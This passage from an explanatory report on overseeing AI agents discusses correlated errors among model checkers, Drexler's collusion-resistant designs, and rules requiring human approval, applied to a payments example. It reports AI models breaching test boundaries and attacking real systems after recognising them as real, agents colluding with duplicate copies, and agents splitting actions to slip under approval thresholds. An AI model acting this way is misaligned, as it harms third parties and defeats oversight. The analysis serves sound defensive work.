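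The monitoring software already existed in July, but OpenAI was not running it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so this may overstate how well the software would work against an unfamiliar attack. The outside investigators did not assess the safeguards or the repairs. They had six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July, and gave the company the right to redact non-public information from their report. Their findings are good evidence of how the agents behaved, but the only evidence that the new boundary is sound is OpenAI's own account.

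### Anthropic's test breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own security test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs a Claude model reached the internet and broke into real systems. The six runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations.

Here a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the internet connection open, so the models did not have to defeat a boundary. The prompt stated that the test was a simulation with no internet access, and the models mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

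In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In its reasoning, it had considered that it might be on the real internet, where publishing the package would be wrong, but then concluded that the setting was simulated. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped the attack when it concluded that the company was real.

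Anthropic thinks the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against concluding much from three incidents that were not designed as a comparison. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic did not identify them until 24 July. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate does not measure how often a model with an open connection will misuse it. Anthropic has not reported how many of the runs had a working connection, and a model that solved its task inside the simulation did not need to look outside it.

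Both companies were testing models by instructing them to attack something, with the usual safeguards reduced or switched off. After the incident, OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of ordinary ChatGPT. An invoice-reading agent is therefore much less likely to probe its boundary than these agents were. The incidents are better evidence of what happens when a capable agent does probe its boundary, and of how long a missing boundary can go unnoticed when nobody checks the connection.

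### The chance that two checkers miss the same case

Suppose every boundary holds and the payments company has two language models check each payment separately. Either can stop a payment, so a bad one gets through only if both miss it. The second model helps only when it catches a bad payment that the first missed.

Say that each checker misses a share *q* of bad payments. Let *X* equal 1 when the first checker misses a given bad payment and 0 when it catches it, and let *Y* do the same for the second. Both have an average of *q* and a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). The correlation *r* between them is the amount by which joint misses exceed what chance would produce, divided by that variance:

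*r* = [P(both miss) − *q*²] / [*q*(1 − *q*)].

Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = *q*² + *r* · *q*(1 − *q*).

If each checker misses 10% of bad payments (*q* = 0.1) and their misses are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), 1% of bad payments get past both. With *r* = 0.6, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%. With *r* = 1, it is 10%, because the second checker catches nothing that the first misses.

If 10 of the company's 10,000 daily payments are bad, one checker lets through one a day. Two independent checkers let through one every ten days, and two checkers whose misses have a correlation of 0.6 let through about two every three days. The second checker catches 90% of the bad payments that got past the first if it is independent, but 36% at that correlation.

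Correlation between checkers increases the rate at which both fail by a larger factor when the checkers are more accurate. If each misses 1% of bad payments, two independent checkers would both miss one in 10,000. With a correlation of *r* = 0.6, they would both miss about 60 in 10,000. A company that multiplies two small error rates can therefore greatly underestimate how often both checkers will miss the same bad payment.

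### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between errors for nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human readers had chosen. Across all pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. If errors on payments behaved the same way, two checkers that each missed 10% would both miss 4.5% on average, 2.4% for the least correlated pair and 6.4% for the most correlated.

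To describe a whole panel, Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics. A panel of *k* judges with average correlation *r* is worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

independent votes. For the nine models this comes to 2.18. Five models already gave almost 2, and at this level of correlation even an unlimited number could not exceed about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

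These questions are more ambiguous than most payments. A third of them came from the items on which the human readers disagreed most, so a model that disagrees with the majority is not always wrong. Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer measure. A test in which the models chose the better of two answers gave a similar result of two effective votes.

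*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard this happened 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. On another the figure was 42%, against about 13%. Unlike the *r* in the formula above, this measure leaves out how often the two models err on the same question. It is relevant when a company treats agreement as confirmation. If two models extract the same wrong account number from an invoice, comparing their answers will not reveal the error.

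Some agreement may reflect bad questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a test of about 12,000 that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same answer, and the test was at fault. But bad questions do not seem to explain most of the agreement. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) flagged 5.5% of its items as possibly having wrong answers, and removing them changed the average error by only about 5%.

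In that study, small models made rough estimates of quantities. Errors from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.91, and errors from different models 0.59. Thirty estimates, each from a different model, would be equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Numerical estimates differ from decisions to approve or reject, but if the same correlations applied to the payment checkers, adding a second copy of the first model would lower the share of missed payments only from 10% to 9.2%, while adding a different model would lower it to 6.3%.

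#### Buying from a different developer

There is only weak evidence that buying the second checker from another company helps. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about seven percentage points on one leaderboard and two on the other. These increases are small compared with the agreement already present between models from different developers. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. The estimation study could not distinguish models of the same family from other models.

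*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested the remedy more directly by giving a fact-checking system an auditor from another model family. Using a different family did not reduce the errors the auditor shared with the original judge. Differences in behaviour did help, such as pairing a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with one that gave verdicts readily. The combination whose errors overlapped least with the judge's improved on the judge by 10 points, while the one whose errors overlapped most improved on it by 3. The study covered only six combinations and two judges, so this is only a hint about what to look for.

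Counting how many known bad cases two products both miss is more useful to a buyer than comparing the names of their developers. The most accurate products do not always make the best combination. In one example from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), a mixed group of models with an average accuracy of 72% answered a question correctly, while a group averaging 81% got it wrong because nearly all its members were GPT models that made the same mistake.

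Better models will not necessarily make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even after allowing for developer and design, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. It also found that models used as judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves. Pairs of better checkers can still miss fewer errors overall. Two future checkers that each missed 2% of bad payments with a correlation of 0.8 would jointly miss 1.6%, well below the 4.5% calculated from Kohli's average. Nearly all of that improvement would come from the first checker, which would miss only 2% on its own.

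#### How to use checkers that disagree

How a company combines its checkers also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The vote missed many of these correct answers because the models that were wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

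A rule that holds a payment when any checker objects would catch more bad payments. It would also raise more false alarms, since every added checker will object to some good payments, and somebody has to look at those. The rule cannot catch bad payments that all the checkers miss, and a fraudster will look for those. The formula gives an average over bad payments as they happen to arrive, but someone who can try many invoices and repeat whatever works will do better than that average.

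The most reliable way to make two checks fail independently is probably to make the second unlike the first. Persuasive wording that fools the invoice-reading agent could also fool a second language model reading the same invoice, but it has no effect on the payments company's checking software, which does not read the invoice's text. The software will fail when the register is wrong, but a cleverly written invoice does not make that more likely.

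Correlated errors can also do harm when systems work for different organisations and were never meant to check one another. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If each firm had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% received none. Some of them were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, but a good candidate whom one model underrates may gain little by applying elsewhere.

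### Drexler's case for systems that check one another

Eric Drexler, who set out the idea in a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks that a well-designed group of AI systems can be trustworthy even if none of its members is. He restates the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He objects to picturing advanced AI as a single being that people must either control or obey, and proposes to divide large tasks the way organisations do:

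- Several AI systems compete to propose plans and to criticise one another's proposals.
- People choose a plan, with advice from other systems that compete to find its problems.
- Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps.
- Separate systems monitor budgets, milestones and compliance, and report to people.

In his view, even extremely capable systems could fill these roles, because no single system would both make a plan and have the power to carry it out. This is separation of duties applied to AI, and the payments company's partition is a small example.

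The scheme fails if the systems collude, for instance if the critics agree to praise a harmful proposal. Drexler proposes choosing conditions that make collusion difficult. These conditions can be compared with what happened in July.

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes it harder | In the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | About 1,200 on the message board |
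| Effect of a refusal | The scheme survives it | The scheme fails | Some agents refused and the attack went on |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | About 95% copies of one model, many with unsolvable tasks |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | A few limited channels | Open, once the boundary had failed |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to the others | One-off and hard to observe | Repeated for days on a shared board |
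| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared | Spread through the board |

Drexler argues that the conditions in the third column are also good engineering. A designer who wants reliable answers would use diverse proposers and critics anyway, limit the connections between them, and give each only the information its task requires. If the models do not learn between problems, each decision is effectively a one-off, and they cannot reciprocate earlier cooperation.

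### The objection that capable systems would cooperate

Critics reply that a group of systems much cleverer than people would see through such an arrangement. If all of them would do better by cooperating than by informing on one another, it is rash to assume that a human designer can make them inform. The systems do not have to share a goal, since each might prefer a world divided among them to one in which people remain in charge. They might not need to communicate either, if each could predict that the others would reason the same way.

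Using copies of the same model makes the problem worse, because a copy deciding whether to report another may treat the decision as one they are both making. Nobody knows how to reliably train a model not to reason this way. Critics also doubt that developers can limit communication between models that work on the internet, or keep models ignorant of their circumstances after training them on much of the text ever written. Some think that building systems to think about deception is itself dangerous.

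In his main reply, Drexler claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion. To refute him, a critic would have to show that collusion is inevitable in every arrangement, and Drexler has seen no explicit argument for that. Showing that one arrangement would fail is not enough, because a designer can choose another.

He concedes that copies will give the same deceptive answer to the same question, so a designer must sometimes count them as a single source. Restricting their messages would still prevent any plan that depends on sharing new information, and denying them a common clock would make it hard to coordinate the timing of their actions. Testers could also restart a saved copy many times and ask it different questions, which makes lying riskier. He would not use copies for the most important roles, such as proposer and critic.

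The logic of the main reply is sound, but it does not establish how likely a particular arrangement is to work, which a regulator or company needs to know when choosing one. Even if a safe arrangement is possible, people might not build it, especially when running many copies of the best available model is cheaper.

The Hugging Face attack bears on some of the premises of Drexler's design, but it does not test the design itself. Nobody had given the agents opposing roles or asked them to watch one another, and as the table shows, almost every condition favoured collusion.

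The large number of agents did not prevent the attack, because numbers hinder collusion only when a scheme needs every agent to take part, and this one did not. Most agents that objected simply left. Some took steps to stop the transfer of private data, but the attack continued. A refusal makes a difference only if the system that refuses can block the action or alert someone who can.

Similar agents cooperated readily. Wijk and colleagues describe agents with identical tasks forming teams with what they called their "exact duplicates", which supports the worry about copies. The designers also could not have relied on self-interest to divide the agents, because some took risks that were almost certain to make them fail their own tasks in order to gather information for the rest, though several hesitated and gave way only under pressure. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain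 settings and believes that this training led to the unauthorised contact. If so, developers can partly change agents' willingness to cooperate.

The investigation itself came closer to what Drexler has in mind. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, including transcripts of agents that were also GPT-5.6 Sol. These copies had a separate role and no part in the original task, and they uncovered a great deal of misconduct. They also made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were analysing. The investigators did not catch the copies lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if they had. A checker running the same model was therefore useful here, but people had to check its work as far as they could.

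The correlated-error studies concern a different premise, that separate systems make different mistakes. Models can share a blind spot without colluding, so an honest critic may still approve a harmful plan. Drexler's proposal needs systems that notice different problems, and the measurements suggest that having different developers is poor evidence that they do. His emphasis on different roles and information fits the findings better.

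None of this tests the most serious form of the objection, that systems far more capable than any that exist could coordinate without exchanging messages. The agents in July could coordinate only by communicating, and they communicated more than 70,000 times. Cutting the channels between them would have removed their means of organising the attack.

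## Which actions would need a human's authorisation

Most of the payments company's 10,000 daily payments now go to the bank without anyone looking at them. Under an authorisation rule, some would have to wait for a person's approval, and the rule has to define which ones before anyone knows what the agents will do. It can select actions by their subject, their size, how hard they are to undo, or the system's level of uncertainty.

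Any rule for deciding which actions need a human's authorisation will hold some harmless actions and let some harmful ones through. For example, a rule that holds every payment to a new supplier would hold a £15 payment for flowers from a new florist but release a £90,000 overpayment to a supplier the company has used for years.

### Decisions listed by subject

The simplest rule reserves a specific decision for people, as governments have done for nuclear launch. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, the US Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American provision states a policy but carries no penalty, and the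 joint affirmation is not a treaty. A 2023 bill would have barred federal spending on a launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

A list of actions that need a human's authorisation works for nuclear launch because the decision is rare and easy to recognise. But a list can include the final decision and omit the steps that lead to it. For example, a president might personally order a launch because an AI system had produced a false warning from radar data. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. That wording also covers the warning, but somebody has to decide which of the many steps in processing radar data are critical.

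The EU's AI Act lists types of system rather than single decisions. It classes some systems as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

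These duties let people intervene, but they do not require approval before any action. A system could reject job applicants all night without anyone approving the rejections, provided a trained employee could monitor it and step in. It is also unclear how much oversight is enough. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to assess this. An auditor can use a checklist, confirming for instance that a stop button exists, or run an experiment to see whether the overseer notices bad outputs. The checklist takes few resources but may be weak evidence that the oversight works, while the experiment takes more and its result may not carry over to another workplace. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

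Article 14 requires prior approval in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that identifies a face in a crowd. The deployer may act on a match only after at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The two may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator, according to the explanatory text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

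The two-person check has a large exception. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim, so the exception may remove the check where people have most to lose. Another article of the Act requires the police to get permission from a judge or an independent authority before using real-time identification in public places, except in urgent cases. But the judge or authority approves the use of the system and will not have seen the match.

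The two-person check is not yet in force. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that will assess systems.

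The same regulation narrows the definition of "safety component", a term that helps determine which systems are high-risk. Whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose its developer sets. A system meant only to improve performance, automate a task or add convenience has no safety function, even inside a regulated product. This keeps trivial features out of the high-risk category, but a test based only on intended purpose would miss a convenience feature that can injure someone when it fails.

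### When a decision counts as the machine's

People and software usually both contribute to a decision, so a rule also has to define how much the software may do before a person must step in. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, permitted by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision and demand that a human intervene, but this may happen only after the decision has been made.

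Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to avoid it by having a clerk sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

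After SCHUFA, the test is how far the outcome depends on the score, even if a human signs the final decision. This closes the gap shown by the nuclear example, where a person makes the final decision but a machine has largely determined it. The rule is also vaguer, because a lender can easily tell whether a human signed but may not know whether it draws "strongly" on a score that it weighs alongside income and existing debts. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed.

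California put a similar distinction into its No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which applies from 1 July 2027. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), divides an employer's use of automated systems into three levels:

- An employer may not "rely solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
- An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must have a human corroborate the decision. If the human cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
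- An employer that relies on the output to a lesser degree does not need corroboration.

The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reviews timecards and reports that an employee is chronically absent. A human reviewer finds from the employee's file that the absences were legally protected leave, so the employer cannot use the report as grounds for dismissal.

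The example works because the reviewer checks evidence the software did not use. The law does not require this, because its text also lets the reviewer rely on the data behind the system's output, although PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* describes the law as requiring other evidence, such as performance reviews. If the timecards were wrong, a reviewer who checked only the timecards would confirm the error.

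The law does not define "primarily relies" either, which will probably lead to litigation, according to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026). The uncertainty may favour employees, because once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer in doubt therefore has a reason to get the corroboration anyway.

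The list of decisions caused more trouble than these definitions. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, calling it "overly broad". Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that he thought it burdened businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools". That version covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, promotion and job assignments, and protected independent contractors as well as employees, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

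The narrower list leaves out decisions that can do as much harm as a dismissal. If scheduling software cuts a worker from five shifts a week to one, the worker loses most of their income, but the employer has not dismissed them and may say it has not disciplined them either. The law also does not help an applicant whom software rejects before a human reads the application.

Another California law from the same day, AB 1979, uses profession to define which decisions it protects. PYMNTS reports that it bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. Such a rule can use an existing boundary, because licensing law defines what only a doctor or nurse may do.

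### Approving everything in one sector

A rule can require approval for everything an AI system does in a given field, instead of listing specific decisions. California's SB 833 would have done this for state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure, such as dams, power supplies and water systems. Its last version (GovBuddy, *SB 833*, 2026) would have required a person to monitor each system in real time and approve "any plan or action proposed by an artificial intelligence system before execution".

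The bill's approval requirement made no distinction between opening a floodgate and dimming a light. A system that adjusts the chlorine in a water supply every ten seconds makes 8,640 adjustments a day, too many for anyone to consider each one. The bill used a figure for serious harm, $500,000 of property damage, only to describe the risks that an agency had to consider in its annual assessment, not to decide which actions needed approval.

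The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 833* (2025) included an exception to avoid requiring human approval too broadly, and the exception changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The March 2025 version exempted existing systems if human oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised them. By July 2025, the exception covered any system, new or existing, for which prior approval would be "substantially disruptive". The agency would instead review that system's actions periodically, and would still have to monitor it in real time. The agency's own oversight staff would decide whether approval was too disruptive.

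The later exception was more workable because the chlorine system could keep running while someone watched it. But approving every action disrupts almost any system that acts often, so an agency could in good faith have applied the exception to nearly everything it ran, which would have removed most of the rule.

The Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to none in June 2025, as LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) records. The bill then waited more than a year in the Assembly, whose appropriations committee held it on 13 August 2026. That usually ends a bill's chances for the session. Even if it had become law, it would not have applied to privately owned utilities.

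The infrastructure case also shows that some actions with very large consequences should not wait for a person. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, would let AI act without approval when it balances the load on an electricity grid within milliseconds, because a human would be too slow to prevent a cascade of failures. They rely instead on safety limits and fallbacks built in beforehand. They would require approval to restore or reconfigure a service after a failure, when a mistake could cause major harm and there is time to think. They consider a supervisor who can take over sufficient for steady operation and for predicting when equipment needs maintenance.

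Delay must therefore count as a possible harm. Requiring approval makes sense when a wrong action would do more damage than a late one. In a power grid, which of the two is worse can change within seconds, so Sharma and Pursiainen expect one system to switch between these arrangements as conditions change. Switching is itself a consequential action, because whoever controls it can turn off the approval requirement.

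### Thresholds of size

A rule based on size requires authorisation for any action above a set limit. A company might require approval for any payment above £25,000, any email to more than 500 people, or any command that deletes more than 100 records. Ordinary software can apply such a rule by comparing two figures, without interpreting anything, so persuasive wording in an invoice cannot make it skip the check.

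The number often measures the wrong thing. The payments company might owe its landlord £60,000 every month, and a rule about large payments would hold the rent for authorisation each time, even though nothing about it had changed. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, but it can misdirect every later payment to that supplier. Some harms have no natural unit. For example, an email revealing a planned takeover to one journalist may do more damage than a newsletter sent to 50,000 customers.

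### Whether the action can be undone

Reversibility comes closer to what people usually fear from an agent, which is a mistake that nobody can repair. The European Law Institute, a body of legal experts, wrote model rules for public authorities that use automated decision systems. They include a question about whether the impact of a decision is reversible. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin gives the scale:

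| Answer | Risk value |
|---|---|
| Easily reversible | 0 |
| Likely to be reversible | 1 |
| Difficult to reverse | 2 |
| Irreversible | 3 or higher |

The authority adds this value to those from its other answers, and the total determines the level of risk. An irreversible decision can therefore have a low total if its other scores are low. The words "or higher" would let a government avoid this by giving irreversibility enough points to make a system high-risk by itself. A high score leads to a detailed assessment of the system before its introduction, but it does not require a person to approve individual decisions.

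Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, sorts decisions into four levels, from those with brief and reversible effects to those with permanent and irreversible ones. At the upper two levels, a human must make the final decision. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, similarly advises organisations to set checkpoints where a person must approve an agent's action, particularly when the step is critical or irreversible. The framework is voluntary, and each organisation identifies its own critical steps.

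Reversibility is harder to judge than these scales suggest, because it depends on the circumstances as much as on the action. An operator can restore a deleted database from a recent backup, but without one the data may be lost for good. Reversibility also depends on timing. A bank may be able to recall a payment within the first hour but not after the recipient has moved the money. An outcome that an institution can reverse may still be permanent for the person affected. An employer can reinstate a wrongly dismissed worker after six months, but by then the worker may have lost their home.

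The criterion also covers too much, because many ordinary actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible. On a strict reading, the payments company would have to approve all 10,000 payments a day, since it could not count on getting any of them back. Reversibility therefore works better combined with size, so that only actions that are both hard to undo and large enough to matter need a human's authorisation.

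### When the system is unsure

Under an uncertainty rule, the agent requests human authorisation only when it is uncertain. The rule can use the model's own estimate of its confidence, disagreement between two models, or a mismatch with an outside record.

With reliable estimates, the calculation is simple. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of having a person check it. If the person always notices an error, the company should hold the payment when

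*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a five-minute check costs £2. The company should then hold a £50 payment if the chance of error is above 4%, and a £4,200 payment if the chance is above about 0.05%, or one in 2,100. Confirming that a model's confidence is accurate to that degree would require examining many thousands of past payments, and the suppliers and frauds would probably change in the meantime. An uncertainty rule is therefore most useful for small, frequent actions, and it is simpler to have a person check every large one.

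The rule also fails when a system is confidently wrong. A competent fraudster makes an invoice look ordinary, which raises the model's confidence. Checking whether models disagree is a limited safeguard, because they often choose the same wrong answer. A model that has doubts may also resolve them before they can trigger any gate, as Claude Mythos 5 did before it published its malicious package.

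Checking for mismatches with outside records avoids part of this problem. The payments company's software can hold a payment that every model in the chain accepts, but it detects only the kinds of error that somebody thought to check for.

### Splitting a large action into small ones

Any threshold can miss a large action that is carried out as many small ones, each below the limit. If the payments company requires approval above £25,000, a single payment of £240,000 needs approval, but 30 payments of £8,000 do not. A rule that protects a database from deletion may not cover a program that deletes the records one by one. Cutting a worker's shifts a little each week can end their job without a dismissal.

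This can happen without any intention to evade the rule. An agent trained to finish tasks quickly may come to favour routes that avoid waiting for approval, simply because those routes scored better in training. A supplier that invoices each delivery separately has the same effect by accident.

Banking regulators had to deal with split transactions long before there were AI agents. Banks in the United States have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the 1970s, and some customers responded by making several smaller deposits. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report. Banks must also add up the cash transactions that they know one person has made in a day. This second rule carries over to AI agents better than the criminal ban, because a running total works whatever the reason for the split, while a prosecutor has to prove what the customer intended.

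EU rules on online payments require a person to act once a running total reaches a limit. Under a 2018 regulation, a bank may let a customer make a payment of up to €30 without the usual identity check. The exemption ends when payments since the last check exceed €100 in total or, if the bank counts payments instead, after five of them. The customer then has to pass the check, and the tally starts again.

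#### What running totals miss

Whoever sets a cumulative limit has to decide what to add up. Counting by agent is easy but weak, because a company can run any number of agents. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents on the message board each sent an average of only about ten messages and files a day, which would look unremarkable on any one agent's record. It is more reliable to count by what the actions affect, such as the account that receives the money or the database that loses the records, though someone who controls 20 accounts can still receive 20 times the limit.

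The limit also needs a time period. A daily limit of £25,000 allows £175,000 in a week. A weekly limit would catch that, but it would also stop more payments to ordinary suppliers, whose legitimate bills add up in the same way. A longer period therefore reduces under-inclusion but increases over-inclusion.

A counter cannot detect some harmful combinations of actions, because their steps have no amounts to add up. An agent might look up which manager approves refunds, read that manager's calendar, and draft an urgent request timed for the first day of the manager's holiday. Each step is harmless alone, but the sequence is harmful because of how the steps fit together. A person or a second system would have to review the whole sequence, which brings the problems of correlated error.

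Totals can also create a new failure. If an agent malfunctions early in the day and uses up the daily allowance, every later payment that day has to wait for approval, including urgent ones.

### Consent to a whole deployment

People can instead authorise a whole programme before its first step. In one version, which Sharma and Pursiainen call "human-in-command", people set the goals, the safety limits and the conditions for calling in a human, and the AI system works within them. A single approval then covers thousands of actions, so splitting an action into smaller ones gains nothing. However, the approver has to judge actions that nobody has yet proposed.

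One proposal would require the legislature's consent before any major deployment of AI in government. Suppose a ministry wants to replace several thousand benefits officers with one system. No individual claim is large enough to need special approval. But changing the system's instructions would change the treatment of every claimant overnight, a change that previously would have needed the cooperation of thousands of officials. An approval threshold for individual decisions would not cover this transfer of power, but a vote on the deployment could at least make it public.

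The European Law Institute's model rules take a weaker approach to the same problem. As Gilbert + Tobin describe the process, the authority that wants to use a high-risk system assesses its effects, an expert panel examines the assessment and tests the system, and the public comments. The authority then decides for itself. The drafters state that the assessment "is not a licensing procedure". The supervisory body can ask the authority to reconsider but cannot overrule it.

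Requiring legislative consent would allow that process to stop a deployment. It would also be slow, and most legislators would depend on the ministry's own account of how the system works. The word "major" brings back the problem of splitting, because a ministry could introduce a national system as a dozen regional pilots, each too small to need a vote. After the vote, the developer may also replace the model, or the ministry may extend the system's use. The model rules provide for reviews after six months and then every two years, or sooner if there are signs of serious harm. A legislature could similarly make its consent expire after a fixed period or a substantial change.

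### A threshold and a daily cap for the payments company

The payments company can combine several of these rules. Suppose that 9,800 of its 10,000 daily payments match the supplier register and a purchase order, and that they are distributed like this:

| Size of payment | Payments a day | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £5,000 | 9,000 | £9 million |
| £5,000 to £25,000 | 700 | £7 million |
| Above £25,000 | 100 | £6 million |

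With a threshold of £5,000, people would have to authorise 59% of the money, but that would take 800 approvals a day. At five minutes each, these would take nearly 67 hours, or the working day of about nine people. A threshold of £25,000 would cover only 27% of the money, but the 100 daily approvals would take a little over eight hours. The company chooses £25,000 because the register and the purchase orders already protect the smaller payments against most errors.

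To deal with splitting, it applies the threshold to each supplier's account over a day instead of to each payment. It also sets a daily cap of £20 million on everything that leaves without approval. That is a quarter more than the £16 million it would expect to pay out this way on an ordinary day. Let *a* be the amount of the next payment, *S* the total already released to the same account that day without approval, and *D* the total released to all accounts without approval. The gate holds the payment if

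*S* + *a* > £25,000 or *D* + *a* > £20 million.

A single payment above £25,000 always meets the first condition, so the company needs no separate rule for it. Some suppliers will reach the limit with legitimate bills. A parcel carrier that sends 300 bills of £120 in a day would be owed £36,000, and an approver could allow the rest of that day's payments to it in one decision. Suppose there are 20 such suppliers.

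Changes to suppliers' bank details move no money, so a limit on amounts does not cover them. The company therefore adds a rule for this type of action, under which a second member of staff has to telephone the supplier and approve the change. Reversibility does not help the company choose which payments need authorisation, since nearly all of them are equally hard to recover.

| What the gate holds | Chosen by | Holds on an ordinary day | Staff time |
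|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to a supplier's bank details | Subject | 30 | 5 hours |
| Payments that take an account above £25,000 that day | Size | 120 | 10 hours |
| Payments that do not match the register or an order | Uncertainty | 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| All further payments once the daily cap is reached | Size | None | None |

This comes to nearly 22 hours of work a day, enough for three people. They look at about 3% of the payments.

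Suppose a fraudster still gets a false account into the register for a supplier with 30 open orders of £8,000 each. Without the running total, the company could lose all £240,000 in a day. The running total lets three payments through and holds the fourth for an approver, who has a chance to limit the loss to £24,000.

The daily cap limits the damage from a different failure. Even with the partition, a fraudulent invoice could make the first agent name genuine orders that were not yet due. If that happened with thousands of orders at once, each payment would go to a real supplier for the right amount, but together the payments could empty the company's bank account. The cap would stop them at £20 million, about £4 million above the normal daily total. That is far too high to catch an ordinary fraud, but a lower cap would interrupt the company's business on busy days.

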